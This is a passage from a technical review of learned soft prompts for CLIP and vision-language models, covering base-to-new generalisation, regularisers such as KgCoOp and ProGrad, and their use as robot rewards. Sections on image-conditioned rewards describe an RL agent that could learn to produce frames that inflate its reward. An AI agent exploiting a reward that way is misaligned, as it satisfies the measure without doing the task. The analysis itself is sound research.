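The test covered only 25 attempts at a single task, and the eight rewordings all meant the same thing. With so few tasks in its training data, the detector could have learned to judge the image while barely using the question. Robometer's scores hardly changed when the instruction named a different drawer, which would look like robustness in a test that used only paraphrases. Still, the gap between 94% and 75% suggests that wording was not this detector's main weakness and that a better text prompt would do little for the images it misjudged.

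The model did even worse when the robot and workspace changed. After Luo fine-tuned it on 400 attempts from a different robot dataset, it scored 52% on the cloth task, close to guessing. Adding those 400 attempts to the original 25 reduced balanced accuracy from 95% to 90%.

Researchers have used learned prompts on the image side to deal with such changes. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Policy Adaptation with Contrastive Prompt Ensemble for Embodied Agents*, put learned vectors into CLIP's image encoder alongside the pieces of the image. Each prompt has eight vectors and handles one source of variation, such as camera position, length of stride or lighting. Training uses ten expert demonstrations per source and pulls together the embeddings of images that should count as equivalent. If z₀ is the ordinary image embedding and zᵢ the embedding with prompt i, the policy receives

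Z = z₀ + Σᵢ ωᵢzᵢ

where the weights ωᵢ depend on the current image. The weighting and the policy train together, while CLIP stays frozen.

Agents with learned prompts trained under four combinations of conditions to find a named object in a simulated house. Under ten new combinations, they succeeded in 79.7% of attempts, compared with 59.0% for agents that used CLIP without prompts. Both figures varied by ±6.4 over three seeds. When the task was to reach a target with a robot arm, the success rates under new conditions were 86.7% with learned prompts and 66.7% without prompts.

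*Learning Adaptive Cross-Embodiment Visuomotor Policy with Contrastive Prompt Orchestration*, by Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), extends the idea to robots whose cameras differ in field of view and rotation. It trains some prompts by comparing images with text and others by comparing images or action sequences.

In both methods, the prompts help the policy interpret the camera images, and the reward comes from elsewhere. A policy with such prompts may still work with a new camera while a CLIP-based reward computed from the same images becomes wrong. The same prompts could in principle be used in the reward's image encoder, but there they would need to make the encoder less sensitive to the camera's position while keeping it sensitive to small differences in the scene, such as whether a drawer is fully closed.

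## Overfitting to the classes or tasks seen in training

CoOp's shared context accepts class names that did not appear in training, but the robustness tests above mostly kept the classes the same, so they are weak evidence of how well it handles new ones. *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by the same team, trained prompts on some of a dataset's classes and tested them on the others. CoOp did worse than a written prompt on the unfamiliar classes in all 11 datasets.

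### Training on half of the classes

Researchers now call this procedure the base-to-new test. It splits a dataset's classes equally into base classes and new classes. Training uses 16 labelled images of each base class and none of the new classes. Researchers then measure accuracy on each group separately, so the model chooses a label for an image of a new class from the new classes only. Zhou and colleagues used a ViT-B/16 image encoder and four context vectors that started from the word vectors of "a photo of a". They tested CoOp and their own method, CoCoOp, and averaged the results of three runs. The table shows percentage accuracy over all 11 datasets and on the human actions of UCF101.

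| Prompt | Base, average | New, average | Base, UCF101 | New, UCF101 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written | 69.34 | 74.22 | 70.53 | 77.50 |
| CoOp | 82.69 | 63.22 | 84.69 | 56.05 |
| CoCoOp | 80.47 | 71.69 | 82.33 | 73.45 |

The new classes seem to be easier than the base classes, since written prompts, which weren't trained on either group, scored about five points higher on them. The fair comparison is therefore between a learned prompt and a written one on the same group. By that measure, CoOp gained 13 points on base classes and lost 11 on new ones. On UCF101 it gained 14 points and lost 21. The loss on new classes was only 0.3 points on ImageNet, where training covered 500 classes, but almost 19 points on surface textures. Training on many classes may protect against overfitting, although the loss on pet breeds was only two points with far fewer classes.

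The written prompts had an advantage, since OpenAI had tuned their wording for each dataset with knowledge of all the classes, including those that the test treats as new. This probably explains little of the gap, because a template such as "a photo of a person doing [CLASS]." contains hardly anything that could favour one half of the actions over the other.

CoOp's reported accuracy on new classes also varies between papers. Yao, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Visual-Language Prompt Tuning with Knowledge-guided Context Optimization*, measured 67.99% instead of 63.22%, and 64.47% instead of 56.05% on UCF101. Jung and Lee (2025), in *Learning Generalizable Prompt for CLIP with Class Similarity Knowledge*, obtained 66.61% and 63.06%. They limited training to 100 passes to save time, which may explain part of the difference. In every version, CoOp scored well below the written prompts.

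In practice, classes seen in training often appear alongside new ones. When Zhou and colleagues allowed each image to be assigned to a class from either group, average accuracy was 65.22% with written prompts, 65.55% with CoOp and 69.13% with CoCoOp. Training CoOp on labelled images had therefore improved on the written prompts by only a third of a percentage point.

### CoCoOp: a context that changes with the image

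Zhou and colleagues blame CoOp's fixed context, which training optimises for one particular set of classes. Conditional Context Optimization (CoCoOp) adjusts the context to each image instead:

1. The image encoder computes the image's embedding x, a vector of 512 numbers.
2. A small network, the Meta-Net, reduces x to 32 numbers with a linear layer, sets the negative ones to zero, and expands the result to 512 numbers with another linear layer. Call its output π(x).
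3. The program adds π(x) to every context vector, so that vector m becomes v_m(x) = v_m + π(x).
4. The text encoder processes the adjusted context with each class name, and the usual formula turns the cosine similarities into probabilities.

Training uses CoOp's cross-entropy loss and updates both the context vectors and the Meta-Net, while CLIP stays frozen. All classes receive the same π(x), which can carry information about the image, such as its being an aerial view, but doesn't directly pick out a class. Zhou and colleagues compare this to captioning and argue that a context describing each image should depend less on the training classes.

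CoCoOp was two points less accurate than CoOp on base classes but more than eight points more accurate on new ones. On new classes, it was still less accurate than the written prompts in 7 of the 11 datasets, by four points on UCF101 and almost 13 on aircraft types. It was more accurate than the written prompts on ImageNet, pet breeds, dishes and scenes.

The Meta-Net raises the number of trained values from 2,048 to 34,816, so the improvement might have come from size alone. To check, Zhou and colleagues trained a CoOp prompt with 60 context vectors, or 30,720 values, on ImageNet. This larger prompt, which doesn't use the image, overfit more than the four-vector CoOp prompt. Its accuracy on new classes was 65.34%, compared with 67.88% for the four-vector prompt and 70.43% for CoCoOp.

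CoCoOp's benefit is less clear with smaller models and fewer images. Zhu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-aligned Gradient for Prompt Tuning*, used a ResNet-50 and four images per class. CoCoOp reached 60.77% on new classes, slightly below CoOp's 61.26%. Yao and colleagues used the same model and number of images but found a clear benefit, with 65.74% for CoCoOp and 59.69% for CoOp. Neither team explains the disagreement.

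A harder test is to use the prompt on a different dataset. Zhou and colleagues trained prompts on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and applied them unchanged to the other ten datasets. CoCoOp averaged 65.74% and CoOp 63.88%, with CoCoOp ahead on every dataset except the one of satellite images. They did not include written prompts in this comparison. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MSGCoOp*, report an average of 65.12% for written prompts. Compared with that figure, CoOp's learned context lowered average accuracy by about 1.2 points, while CoCoOp's raised it by about 0.6.

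CoOp and CoCoOp performed similarly under domain shift. CoCoOp averaged 59.90% accuracy on the four altered versions of ImageNet, less than a point above CoOp. It was slightly worse than CoOp on the new photos and about a point better on each of the other three sets.

CoCoOp's main drawback is that it needs much more computation than CoOp. Its prompts change with every image, so it can't reuse stored text embeddings as CoOp does. To classify one ImageNet photo, it has to compute 1,000 new embeddings, one for each class. Because of memory limits, Zhou and colleagues trained it on one image at a time and made only ten passes through the data. Yao and colleagues measured training times of 160 milliseconds per image for CoCoOp and 6 for CoOp.

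### How long should the context be?

The CoCoOp experiments give conflicting evidence about context length. Zhou and colleagues chose four vectors because the CoOp experiments had linked short contexts to robustness under domain shift. When they compared 4, 8 and 16 vectors, longer contexts did clearly better on new classes and about equally well on base classes. However, the 60-vector CoOp prompt did worse on new classes than the four-vector one.

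These results are compatible because the comparisons differed in more than prompt length. The domain-shift test used familiar classes in unfamiliar styles. The comparison of 4 to 16 vectors used unfamiliar classes, initialized every vector randomly, and apparently included the Meta-Net. The 60-vector prompt had no Meta-Net, and Zhou and colleagues tested it only on ImageNet. So a moderate increase in length may help where a very large one hurts, or length may help only when the context also depends on the image.

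The vectors' starting values also affect generalisation. Four vectors that started as "a photo of a" generalised better than four that started from random values, and eight that started from random values did slightly better than either. The experiments did not include eight vectors that started from words. Anyone choosing a length for new classes would have to test it on classes left out of training.

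### Staying close to the written prompt

Yao and colleagues noticed that the datasets on which CoOp lost the most accuracy on new classes were also those on which its text embeddings had moved furthest from the written prompt's. Surface textures had both the largest movement and the largest relative loss, about 21%. Their method, Knowledge-guided Context Optimization (KgCoOp), adds a penalty for this distance to CoOp's loss:

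L = L_CoOp + λ · (1/K) Σᵢ ‖wᵢ − wᵢ⁰‖²

Here K is the number of base classes, wᵢ is the learned prompt's embedding for class i, and wᵢ⁰ is the embedding from "a photo of a [CLASS]". The penalty covers only base classes, but all classes share one context, so a context that barely changes the embeddings of base classes is unlikely to change those of new classes much.

With λ = 8, accuracy was 80.73% on base classes, 1.9 points lower than in Yao and colleagues' own run of CoOp, and 73.60% on new classes, 5.6 points higher. Training took no longer than CoOp's because the program computes the written prompts' embeddings only once. Adding the same penalty to CoCoOp raised its accuracy on new classes from 71.69% to 74.75%, slightly above that of the written prompts, but lowered its accuracy on base classes by 2.5 points.

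Zhu and colleagues' method, ProGrad, restricts the direction of each training step instead of the total distance. It computes two gradients for the context vectors. One, G_d, comes from the labelled images. The other, G_g, comes from a loss that grows as the predictions depart from those of the written prompt. If the two gradients agree (G_d · G_g ≥ 0), ProGrad uses G_d unchanged. If they conflict, it removes the conflicting part:

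G = G_d − (G_d · G_g / ‖G_g‖²) G_g

The remaining step is perpendicular to G_g, so to a first approximation it fits the labels without moving the predictions further from those of the written prompt. In Yao and colleagues' comparison, ProGrad reached 82.48% accuracy on base classes and 70.75% on new ones. It kept more of CoOp's gain on base classes than KgCoOp did, but recovered less of the accuracy that CoOp lost on new classes.

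Both methods use the written prompt as a source of general knowledge, and they preserve its mistakes too. Zhu and colleagues found that the written prompt had also misclassified a large share of the images that ProGrad got wrong and CoOp got right.

A simpler remedy is to stop training sooner. With one labelled image per class, Zhu and colleagues saw CoOp's accuracy on cars and pets fall by up to four points as training went on. Wang and colleagues compared an ImageNet prompt after 5 and 100 passes through the training data. The extra passes raised accuracy on ImageNet from 70.52% to 71.59% but lowered the average on ten other datasets from 65.92% to 64.17%, below the average for written prompts. Accuracy on the training classes kept improving, so it could not be used to decide when to stop.

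### Preserving how classes relate

KgCoOp compares each class's learned-prompt embedding only with the embedding from that class's written prompt. Jung and Lee compared the classes with one another. They trained CoOp on half of EuroSAT's ten satellite image classes, then measured how similar the embeddings of all ten were. With the learned prompt, "River" was more similar to "Forest" than to "Sea or Lake", and "Sea or Lake" was oddly similar to "Highway or Road". None of these confusions appeared with the written prompts. The model also mixed up test images of rivers and lakes when it used the learned prompt.

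Their remedy, Similarity Alignment Regularization (SAR), first turns one class's similarities to the other classes into probabilities:

P_ij = exp(cos(wᵢ, wⱼ)/τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(cos(wᵢ, w_k)/τ)

It then penalises the difference between these probabilities under the learned prompt and a set of written prompts. The list of classes includes 200 extra names, generated by ChatGPT-4o to resemble the base classes, which need no images because the penalty involves only text. At each step the program compares every class with 64 randomly chosen others, which adds noise and makes overfitting harder.

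SAR raised CoOp's accuracy on new classes from 66.61% to 73.75%, and on the new actions of UCF101 from 63.06% to 76.22%, without lowering accuracy on base classes. Most of the improvement came from the similarity penalty and the invented classes, and most of the rest came from averaging several written prompts. SAR increased training time on ImageNet from 40 to 65 minutes. Jung and Lee set the strength of the penalty separately for different datasets, which would be hard for a user who does not know the future classes.

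Wang and colleagues' MSGCoOp keeps its learned prompts close to class descriptions that are more detailed than a template. GPT-4 writes these descriptions by answering five questions about how each class looks, such as which visual cue sets it apart from other pets. The method keeps the four answers most consistent with the rest and averages their embeddings. It then trains four prompts at once, with one penalty that keeps their average embedding near that of the descriptions and another that keeps the prompts different from each other. Accuracy was 81.40% on base classes and 75.05% on new ones. Replacing the descriptions with ordinary templates lowered the overall score by only 0.8 points, so most of the benefit over CoOp came from staying close to sensible text, even if it wasn't detailed.

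### Where the results stand in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers usually report the harmonic mean of accuracy on base classes (B) and accuracy on new classes (N), H = 2BN/(B + N), which is high only when both accuracies are high. The written prompts score 71.70, and CoOp scores 71.66 in the original test.

Most of the highest scores come from methods that also insert learned vectors into the image encoder. *Guided Prompt Evolution for Vision-Language Models Adaptation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoPrompt, which generates prompts for several layers of both encoders. After each pass over the data, EvoPrompt freezes the direction of the update just learned, but later passes can rescale that update and add new ones. A penalty keeps the outputs of both encoders near those of unmodified CLIP. EvoPrompt's harmonic mean is 81.95. *ProCAP* (2026), which trains prompts in nine layers along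 with modules that exchange information between image and text, reaches 81.33. Its results vary most between runs on textures, satellite images and aircraft.

The table compares EvoPrompt with methods that train only the text side. TCP is a text-side method that appears in Zhang and colleagues' comparison.

| Method | Encoders with learned prompts | Base, average | New, average | Base, UCF101 | New, UCF101 |
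| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written prompt | none | 69.34 | 74.22 | 70.53 | 77.50 |
| ProGrad | text | 82.48 | 70.75 | 84.33 | 74.94 |
| KgCoOp | text | 80.73 | 73.60 | 82.89 | 76.67 |
| CoOp with SAR | text | 82.79 | 73.75 | 85.28 | 76.22 |
| MSGCoOp | text | 81.40 | 75.05 | 83.52 | 77.05 |
| TCP | text | 84.13 | 75.36 | 87.13 | 80.77 |
| EvoPrompt | text and image | 85.90 | 78.35 | 88.34 | 81.30 |

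Learned prompts no longer have to do worse than written ones on unfamiliar classes, but the best text-side methods are only about a point ahead on average. Several years of work went mostly into recovering the accuracy that CoOp had lost on these classes. TCP's three-point lead on new actions is the most encouraging result for robotics. Researchers have compared methods on the same 11 datasets, with the same splits, since 2022, so some of the progress may reflect choices that happen to suit those datasets.

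Researchers are still developing prompts that depend on the image. *AttriPrompt* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses features from inside the image encoder to select prompts from a shared pool, and a penalty keeps the resulting text embeddings near the unprompted ones. Methods that don't learn prompts can overfit too. *MMLoP* (2026) reports that CLIP-LoRA, which adds small trainable corrections to CLIP's weights, reaches 85.32% accuracy on base classes and 70.63% on new ones.

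Marouf, Oublal and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Mode Connectivity for Base-to-Novel Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, give a reason why the trade-off persists. They trained prompts both to fit the labels and to stay near the written embeddings, then measured the gradients of the two objectives at the end of training. The gradients opposed each other in all eight cases, so a single prompt could improve on one objective only by doing worse on the other.

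Their method trains two prompts, one mainly to fit the base classes and one mainly to stay near the written prompt, and mixes the resulting embeddings:

w = w_close + α (w_fit − w_close), rescaled to length 1

Training also requires every mixture of the two to classify the base classes well. Starting from CoOp, the method reached an average harmonic mean of 77.23, compared with 76.45 for the single-prompt method it builds on. The best α was 0.20, which puts the final embedding much nearer the cautious prompt. Marouf and colleagues acknowledge that they can't find the best α from the base classes alone. They chose it on two datasets where they also had labels for the new classes.

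### From unseen classes to unseen tasks

The points below are inferences from the classification results and the reward formulas, because no published experiment appears to have tested a CoOp-style reward on unseen tasks.

For a reward with a learned prompt, an unseen task is one that a user can name in the prompt but that did not appear in the training images. Its difficulty depends on what is new. After training on opening drawers and doors, "open the cupboard" involves a new object but a familiar kind of change, while "pour the water" involves a new kind of change. "Close the drawer" involves a familiar object but reverses the change, and it may be the most dangerous of the three.

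Suppose training ranks later frames above earlier ones in videos of things opening. The shared context can lower the training loss by adding roughly the same vector u to every task's embedding, where u points towards images that look more open. This helps with "open the cupboard", but u is also added to "close the drawer", so the reward for that task would rise partly with how open the drawer is.

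Accuracy on new classes doesn't measure this error, because a classifier compares the scores of different names on one image, whereas a reward compares the scores of one name on different images. Ignoring the rescaling to length 1, adding a vector u to every name's embedding changes the score of image f by u · f under every name. This leaves the classifier's choice the same but shifts the reward by an amount that varies between frames. Conversely, if training raises one task's score by the same amount on all images, the classifier will choose that task too often, but the ranking of frames within the task won't change. CoOp's 21-point loss on new actions is therefore a reason to suspect that a reward would be worse too, but we can't use it to predict how much worse.

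To find out whether a learned prompt has overfit to its training tasks, a researcher would have to hold back whole tasks, with labelled successes and failures for each, because frames held back from the training tasks can't reveal the problem. UCF101 has about 50 base classes and as many new ones. Robot datasets are often much narrower. The main test of *Adapt2Reward* had robot videos of only three tasks, and the method needed varied human videos to do well on new ones.

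The remedies from classification carry over in part. KgCoOp's penalty has a useful property for a reward. If the learned and written embeddings have length 1 and lie a distance d apart, then for every image embedding f of length 1

|w · f − w⁰ · f| ≤ d

The learned reward can't differ from the written one by more than d on any image, including new ones. On ImageNet, Yao and colleagues report an average squared distance of 0.18 without the penalty and 0.006 with λ = 8, which correspond to distances of about 0.42 and 0.08. Even a distance of 0.08 could do harm, since CLIP's scores for matching and non-matching images often differ by only about 0.1.

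A small d also keeps the written prompt's errors. If the written prompt scores a gripper at the handle higher than an open drawer, as in the invented example earlier, a strong penalty prevents the labels from correcting it. SAR has a similar drawback for tasks. It preserves the similarities between written descriptions, and CLIP's text encoder gives high similarity to instructions that differ only by a negation or a swapped order. These similarities are mostly sensible for flower names, but training ought to change some of them for robot instructions.

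### When the image moves the goal

CoCoOp generalised better than CoOp, which might make it look like the natural choice for a reward. But a written prompt or a CoOp prompt gives the reward one fixed vector as its goal, and with CoCoOp that vector would depend on the frame under judgement:

r(f) = cos(w(f), f)

A frame could then score higher either by coming closer to the goal or by turning the goal vector towards itself. Suppose a success is 26° from the fixed goal vector and a near miss is 37° from it, so their cosine scores are 0.90 and 0.80. If the near miss turns the goal vector 16° towards itself, the angle between them falls to 21° and its score rises to 0.93, above the 0.90 of a success that leaves the vector in place.

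CoCoOp's training does little to prevent an image from raising the cosine similarity for every class at once, because its loss, like CoOp's, ignores an increase that all classes share. The Meta-Net can produce such an increase because its output goes into every prompt. An agent rewarded with the plain cosine similarity could learn to create images that trigger it.

Two changes might limit the damage, though nobody appears to have tested them. The program could compute the Meta-Net's output from the first frame of an episode and keep it fixed. The context would still adapt to the camera and the lighting, but not to anything the agent did afterwards. This would also save time, because the text encoder would run once per episode instead of once per frame. Alternatively, the reward could be the probability of the goal prompt relative to prompts for failure or other tasks. The same frame would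 adjust all the prompts, so an increase shared by all their scores would cancel out, but a frame could still raise the goal's score more than the others'.

### New images on a familiar task

Overfitting in a learned prompt can affect an agent even when its task was in the training set. The agent keeps reaching states that no demonstration contained, and it returns most often to those that score well. The base-to-new test doesn't reproduce these conditions, because its test images of base classes come from the same collection as the training images and nobody selects them for their scores.

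A small error rate can therefore matter a lot. Suppose a learned prompt wrongly gives a high score to one in 1,000 of the frames that an untrained agent produces. On a test set of such frames, the prompt would look excellent. Over a million steps, the agent would meet about 1,000 of these errors even if it learned nothing. When it does learn, each error reinforces the actions that led to it, so the errors become more frequent.

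None of the methods above was designed for this problem. Penalties that keep a learned prompt near the written one limit new errors on any image, by the bound given earlier. But invented class names and held-out tasks don't show how the reward behaves on states that only a trained policy reaches. Testing this requires frames from policies trained on the reward itself.

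## What is lost when vectors replace sentences

A person who wants a robot to close a drawer can write "a closed drawer" and start training right away. The description needs no examples, and the same method works for any other task that can be named. Anyone can read the description, edit it or combine it with another. Learned prompts lose some or all of these advantages, depending on how much of the written description they replace.

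### Five uses of a sentence

A shared context is used with every task name, and a class-specific context with only one. A text embedding that is fitted directly contains no words.

| What a sentence offers | Shared context and task name | Class-specific context | Free text embedding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Setting a task without examples | yes, after training on other tasks | no | no |
| Setting any task that has a name | yes, but less reliably | trained tasks only | trained tasks only |
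| Reading | name only | name only | nothing |
| Editing | name only | needs retraining | needs retraining |
| Combining | by wording or arithmetic | by arithmetic | by arithmetic |

With a shared context, the people who set new tasks don't have to be the people who supply the examples. A company could train one context on fifty tasks, and a customer could then type in the fifty-first, as with an ordinary written reward. The task name can be a full sentence, since 59 of CLIP's 77 tokens remain after the 16 context vectors and the start and end markers. But the reward would be less reliable on the customer's task than one using a written prompt, since CoOp was 11 points less accurate than written prompts on classes it hadn't trained on.

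With a class-specific context, each new task needs its own examples. A user could borrow the vectors of a related task, but training fitted those vectors to only one task name. A free text embedding has no task name to replace. However, it can capture a goal better than a sentence can when the goal is easier to show than to describe, such as what one household considers a tidy table.

Being able to edit the task description matters most when training goes wrong. Suppose the robot closes the drawer but knocks over a cup. If the reward is written in words, its author can change the description to "a closed drawer and an upright cup" and try again a minute later. A shared context allows the same edit. CLIP may not respond to the new words as intended, but trying them takes little effort. Changing a free embedding requires collecting and labeling frames with fallen cups, then training again.

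Combining descriptions survives better, because every form produces a vector in the same space as ordinary text embeddings. A program can subtract the embedding of "a cup lying on its side" from a learned drawer vector. A shared context even has a small advantage here. If training has added roughly the same vector u to every task's embedding, subtracting one task from its opposite removes it:

(w_open + u) − (w_close + u) = w_open − w_close

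Any useful correction in u disappears too. Vectors fitted separately don't share their errors in this way, so the errors remain.

Combining written descriptions isn't reliable either. Luo and colleagues tried to make the reward model Robometer more sensitive to which drawer the instruction named. They subtracted each attempt's score under "open the top drawer" from its score under "open the middle drawer". Naming the top drawer had raised the scores of attempts that opened the middle one, so the subtraction penalised the real successes. The chance that a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen wrong-drawer attempt fell from 58% to 19%.

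A sentence can also move to a different model, whereas learned vectors are fitted to one. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) tests how much this matters in a VLM that generates text. The researchers trained one to three vectors to help Qwen3-VL-8B find objects in 20 specialised image collections, then loaded the same vectors into the newer Qwen3.5-9B. Detection improved on 13 collections and got worse on seven. The average score on the newer model rose from 9.9 to 10.7 out of 100, compared with 14.7 on the original model. Still, the vectors transferred better than written descriptions derived from them on 18 of the 20 collections. Transfer between CLIP versions may not be possible, because their vector sizes differ.

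### The circularity objection

To learn a prompt for closing a drawer, someone has to label frames as closed or not closed, and those labels already define the task. The learned prompt is therefore one more way of fitting a reward to labelled data. A fair comparison is with other reward models trained on the same labels, since beating a written prompt that used no data proves little.

*A Survey of Low-shot Vision-Language Model Adaptation via Representer Theorem* (2024) describes a linear probe, zero-shot CLIP and CoOp as classifiers that compare image features with one vector per class and differ mainly in where those vectors come from. When a reward for a single task uses freely fitted success and failure embeddings, even this difference nearly disappears, because the reward has the form of logistic regression.

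The objection is weaker when a shared context is applied to a new task, because labels for drawers and doors don't define "open the cupboard". The alternatives to the learned prompt there are a written prompt and reward models that take an instruction as input and have trained on the same videos.

Defenders of learned prompts can reply that these prompts may need fewer labels than a model trained from scratch, because they pass through CLIP's text encoder, which has already learned from millions of captions what a closed drawer looks like. The evidence only partly supports this. On one dataset in *CLIP's Visual Embedding Projector is a Few-shot Cornucopia*, with one labelled image per class, CoOp reached 62.80% accuracy and a linear probe reached 40.80%. But the written prompt reached 61.80% without any images, so almost all of CoOp's lead over the probe came from knowledge that the written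 prompt also uses.

Other methods can use that knowledge without learning a prompt. LP++, a linear probe that draws on the text embeddings of the class names, reached 65.41% with the same single image per class. *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models* describes another linear probe. For a reward, it would start from the embedding of "a closed drawer" and adjust its 512 numbers, rescaling the vector to length 1 after every update. *CLIP-Adapter* (2021) keeps the written prompts and trains small added layers. It reports higher accuracy than CoOp at every training-set size it tested, over the same 11 datasets.

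Results with larger VLMs are similar. In the object-detection experiments with Qwen3-VL-8B, the unmodified model averaged 10.8 with class names as its prompt. With ten labelled images per collection, learned prompts raised this to 14.2, as did the best version of LoRA, which trains small corrections to the model's weights. Grounding DINO, a model built specifically to detect objects, scored 17.3 before any training and 35.7 after training on the same images. Even allowing for the detector's initial advantage, a user with ten labelled images would do much better by using them to train it. On medical images the detector scored 35.3 and the learned prompts 0.0, so the prompts evidently couldn't supply knowledge that the VLM lacked.

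*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* also compares the two methods on a robot's policy, using ten demonstrations per task. The table shows success rates in percent in a simulated kitchen. The first LoRA figure is for training that excludes the part of the model that produces the robot's actions, and the second is for training that includes it.

| Task | Unmodified policy | Learned prompt | LoRA |
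| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move an object from counter to cabinet | 5.0 | 23.3 | 23.3 / 26.7 |
| Turn on a tap | 5.0 | 31.7 | 21.7 / 26.7 |
| Open a drawer | 30.0 | 21.7 | 66.7 / 78.3 |

On the drawer task, the prompt fitted the demonstrations well but made a fairly competent policy worse. Stopping the training early raised the success rate to 45.0%, still far below LoRA's. Training fewer parameters therefore doesn't guarantee better use of the same examples. These prompts control a policy, though, and prompts used in a reward might behave differently.

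The most direct evidence about rewards comes from Luo and colleagues, although they tested no learned prompts. They trained a success classifier for a single drawer task on labels from the simulator. They then trained copies of the same policy, using either the classifier or Robometer, which reads an instruction, as the reward. With the classifier, success rose by 15.9 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures fell by about one point. With Robometer, success rose by 8.4 points and wrong-drawer failures by 3.8. Given enough labels for one task, a reward can evidently do well without any text.

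So the reply works against a reward model that starts from scratch with very few labels, but not against one that starts from the text embedding and trains on the same labels. Measuring how many labelled frames each kind of reward needs would settle the question for robots, but no published experiment appears to have done this.

### Looking up the nearest words

Even if a learned prompt can't define the task as a sentence does, a person may be able to find out what it contains by translating it into text. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) gives two requirements for that text. It must be scrutable, meaning that a reader can make sense of it, and faithful, meaning that it lies close to the learned vectors or does the task about as well when used in their place.

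Zhou and colleagues tried the simplest method on CoOp. For each of the 16 context vectors, they searched CLIP's vocabulary for the word or word fragment at the smallest Euclidean distance. A few of the results suit their datasets:

| Dataset | Some of the nearest words |
| --- | --- |
| Pet breeds | "fluffy", "paw", "cart", "harlan" |
| Dishes | "enjoyed", "lc", "matches", "nytimes" |
| Surface textures | "pretty", "boxed", "seed", "mountain" |
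| Human actions | "meteorologist", "parents", "masterful", "exe" |

The words nearest to the learned vectors don't form a meaningful prompt when read in order. The researchers suspect that the vectors may encode meanings that no existing word covers, but they draw no firm conclusion because a vector's meaning may differ from that of its nearest word.

They also observed that when the vectors started as "a photo of a", the nearest words after training were mostly still those words. A user who looked them up would see an ordinary written prompt, even though training had changed how the model classified images.

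Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, produced this mismatch on purpose. They worked with GPT-2, a language model, and trained prompts to classify text while staying close to a sentence of their choice:

L = L_task + γ · ‖V − V_text‖² / M

Here V contains the M learned vectors, V_text contains the word vectors of the chosen text, and γ = 0.01 sets how strongly training keeps V close to V_text. The chosen texts were 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random passages. Across five datasets, the words nearest to the learned vectors usually matched the chosen text almost exactly, while accuracy fell by about 2% or less relative to prompts trained without the constraint. One prompt sorted news articles by topic with 89.2% accuracy, although its nearest words were an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another prompt graded film reviews, and its nearest words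 were a line of computer code.

Keeping a learned prompt close to a given text lowered accuracy by about 1.5% on average, whether the text described the task or was unrelated to it. A prompt's closeness to a text is therefore a poor test of how faithfully the text describes what the prompt does.

Learned vectors can match a chosen text and still keep most of their accuracy, partly because each word is the nearest one for a whole region of vectors, and a deep network can respond very differently to two points in the same region. The loss of accuracy fell from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest. With only four vectors, a length that CoOp often uses, it was hard to match the text and keep the accuracy. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with CLIP.

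Khashabi and colleagues also see a security risk. A supplier could describe a prompt for ranking job applicants by the harmless words nearest to its vectors, even though the prompt discriminates against a minority. A robot's owner who buys a ready-made reward could be misled in the same way.

### Translating vectors into sentences

Newer methods use a model to put the whole learned prompt into words. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, trained a copy of the language model Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of learned prompts and task descriptions, then used its translations as prompts for tasks outside its training data. The translations achieved about 32% of the learned prompts' performance, compared with 13% for an earlier method. The original human-written descriptions performed close to the same as the translations, so much of the loss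 may come from using a sentence at all.

Some translations of learned prompts were fluent but wrong. A prompt that graded film reviews from terrible to great was translated as an instruction to sort messages into invitations, retweets and information. Even the accurate translations describe only the task, because the training data contained nothing about how a prompt solves it. Someone using a reward for a drawer task already knows the task and needs to find out whether the reward responds to the drawer or to the gripper beside it.

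In the detection experiments, the researchers asked the VLM to describe the objects in each training image with the learned vectors in place, then condensed the answers into one instruction. This instruction scored 12.5, matching the score of the best automatic search for wording, but the same procedure without the learned vectors scored 12.2. The vectors helped on ten collections and hurt on the other ten, so most of the instruction's value came from the images and the model.

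The same researchers found that the vectors' content depends on what the words leave out. When they removed the class name from the query, the learned vectors' nearest neighbours were pieces of images showing the unnamed object, but this resemblance disappeared when the name was present. In a prompt with a shared context and a task name, the context may likewise contain little recognisable description of the task.

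### PromptSpLiCE: from "farmland" to "baseman"

The text embedding is a better place to look than the context vectors, because it is the vector that a CLIP reward compares with each image. Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *What Does Prompt Learning Change?*, describe this embedding as a mixture of ordinary words, before and after CoOp's training. Their method, PromptSpLiCE, works as follows:

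1. Take the 10,000 most frequent words from a large collection of image captions and compute CLIP's text embedding for each.
2. Subtract the average of these embeddings from every word and from the prompt's embedding, then rescale each result to length 1. This removes a component that all CLIP text embeddings share.
3. Find non-negative amounts a₁, a₂, … of the words that rebuild the prompt's embedding while using few words.

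If cⱼ is the processed embedding of word j and z that of the prompt, step 3 minimises

½ ‖Σⱼ aⱼcⱼ − z‖² + λ Σⱼ aⱼ

A larger λ gives a shorter list of words and a less accurate reconstruction.

For a reward, this would split the score into parts. Let μ be the average word embedding, f the image embedding and s a constant that restores the mixture to length 1. Then

reward ≈ s (μ · f + Σⱼ aⱼcⱼ · f)

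so each word adds its own similarity to the image, weighted by its amount.

Kamiya and colleagues applied the method to CoOp prompts trained on 16 images per class, starting from "a photo of a". On average over 11 datasets, only 1.6 of a class's ten leading words were still in the top ten after training. Another 6.8 had fallen below rank 100, and about as many words had risen from below rank 100 into the top ten. Pet breeds kept the most leading words (3.1), satellite images kept the fewest (0.3), and human actions kept 1.2.

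For the satellite class "Annual Crop Land", "farmland" and "crops" dropped out of the top ten words, and "defend" and "baseman" (a baseball player) entered. Other classes kept part of their meaning. For the action "Bench Press", "lifting" and "bench" stayed near the top, "press" and "pressing" fell, and "fails" and "moroccan" rose.

The researchers' sensitivity analysis suggests why odd words can gain. For an image of the correct class, a little more of word j raises the cosine similarity in proportion to

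cⱼ · f − (w · f)(w · cⱼ)

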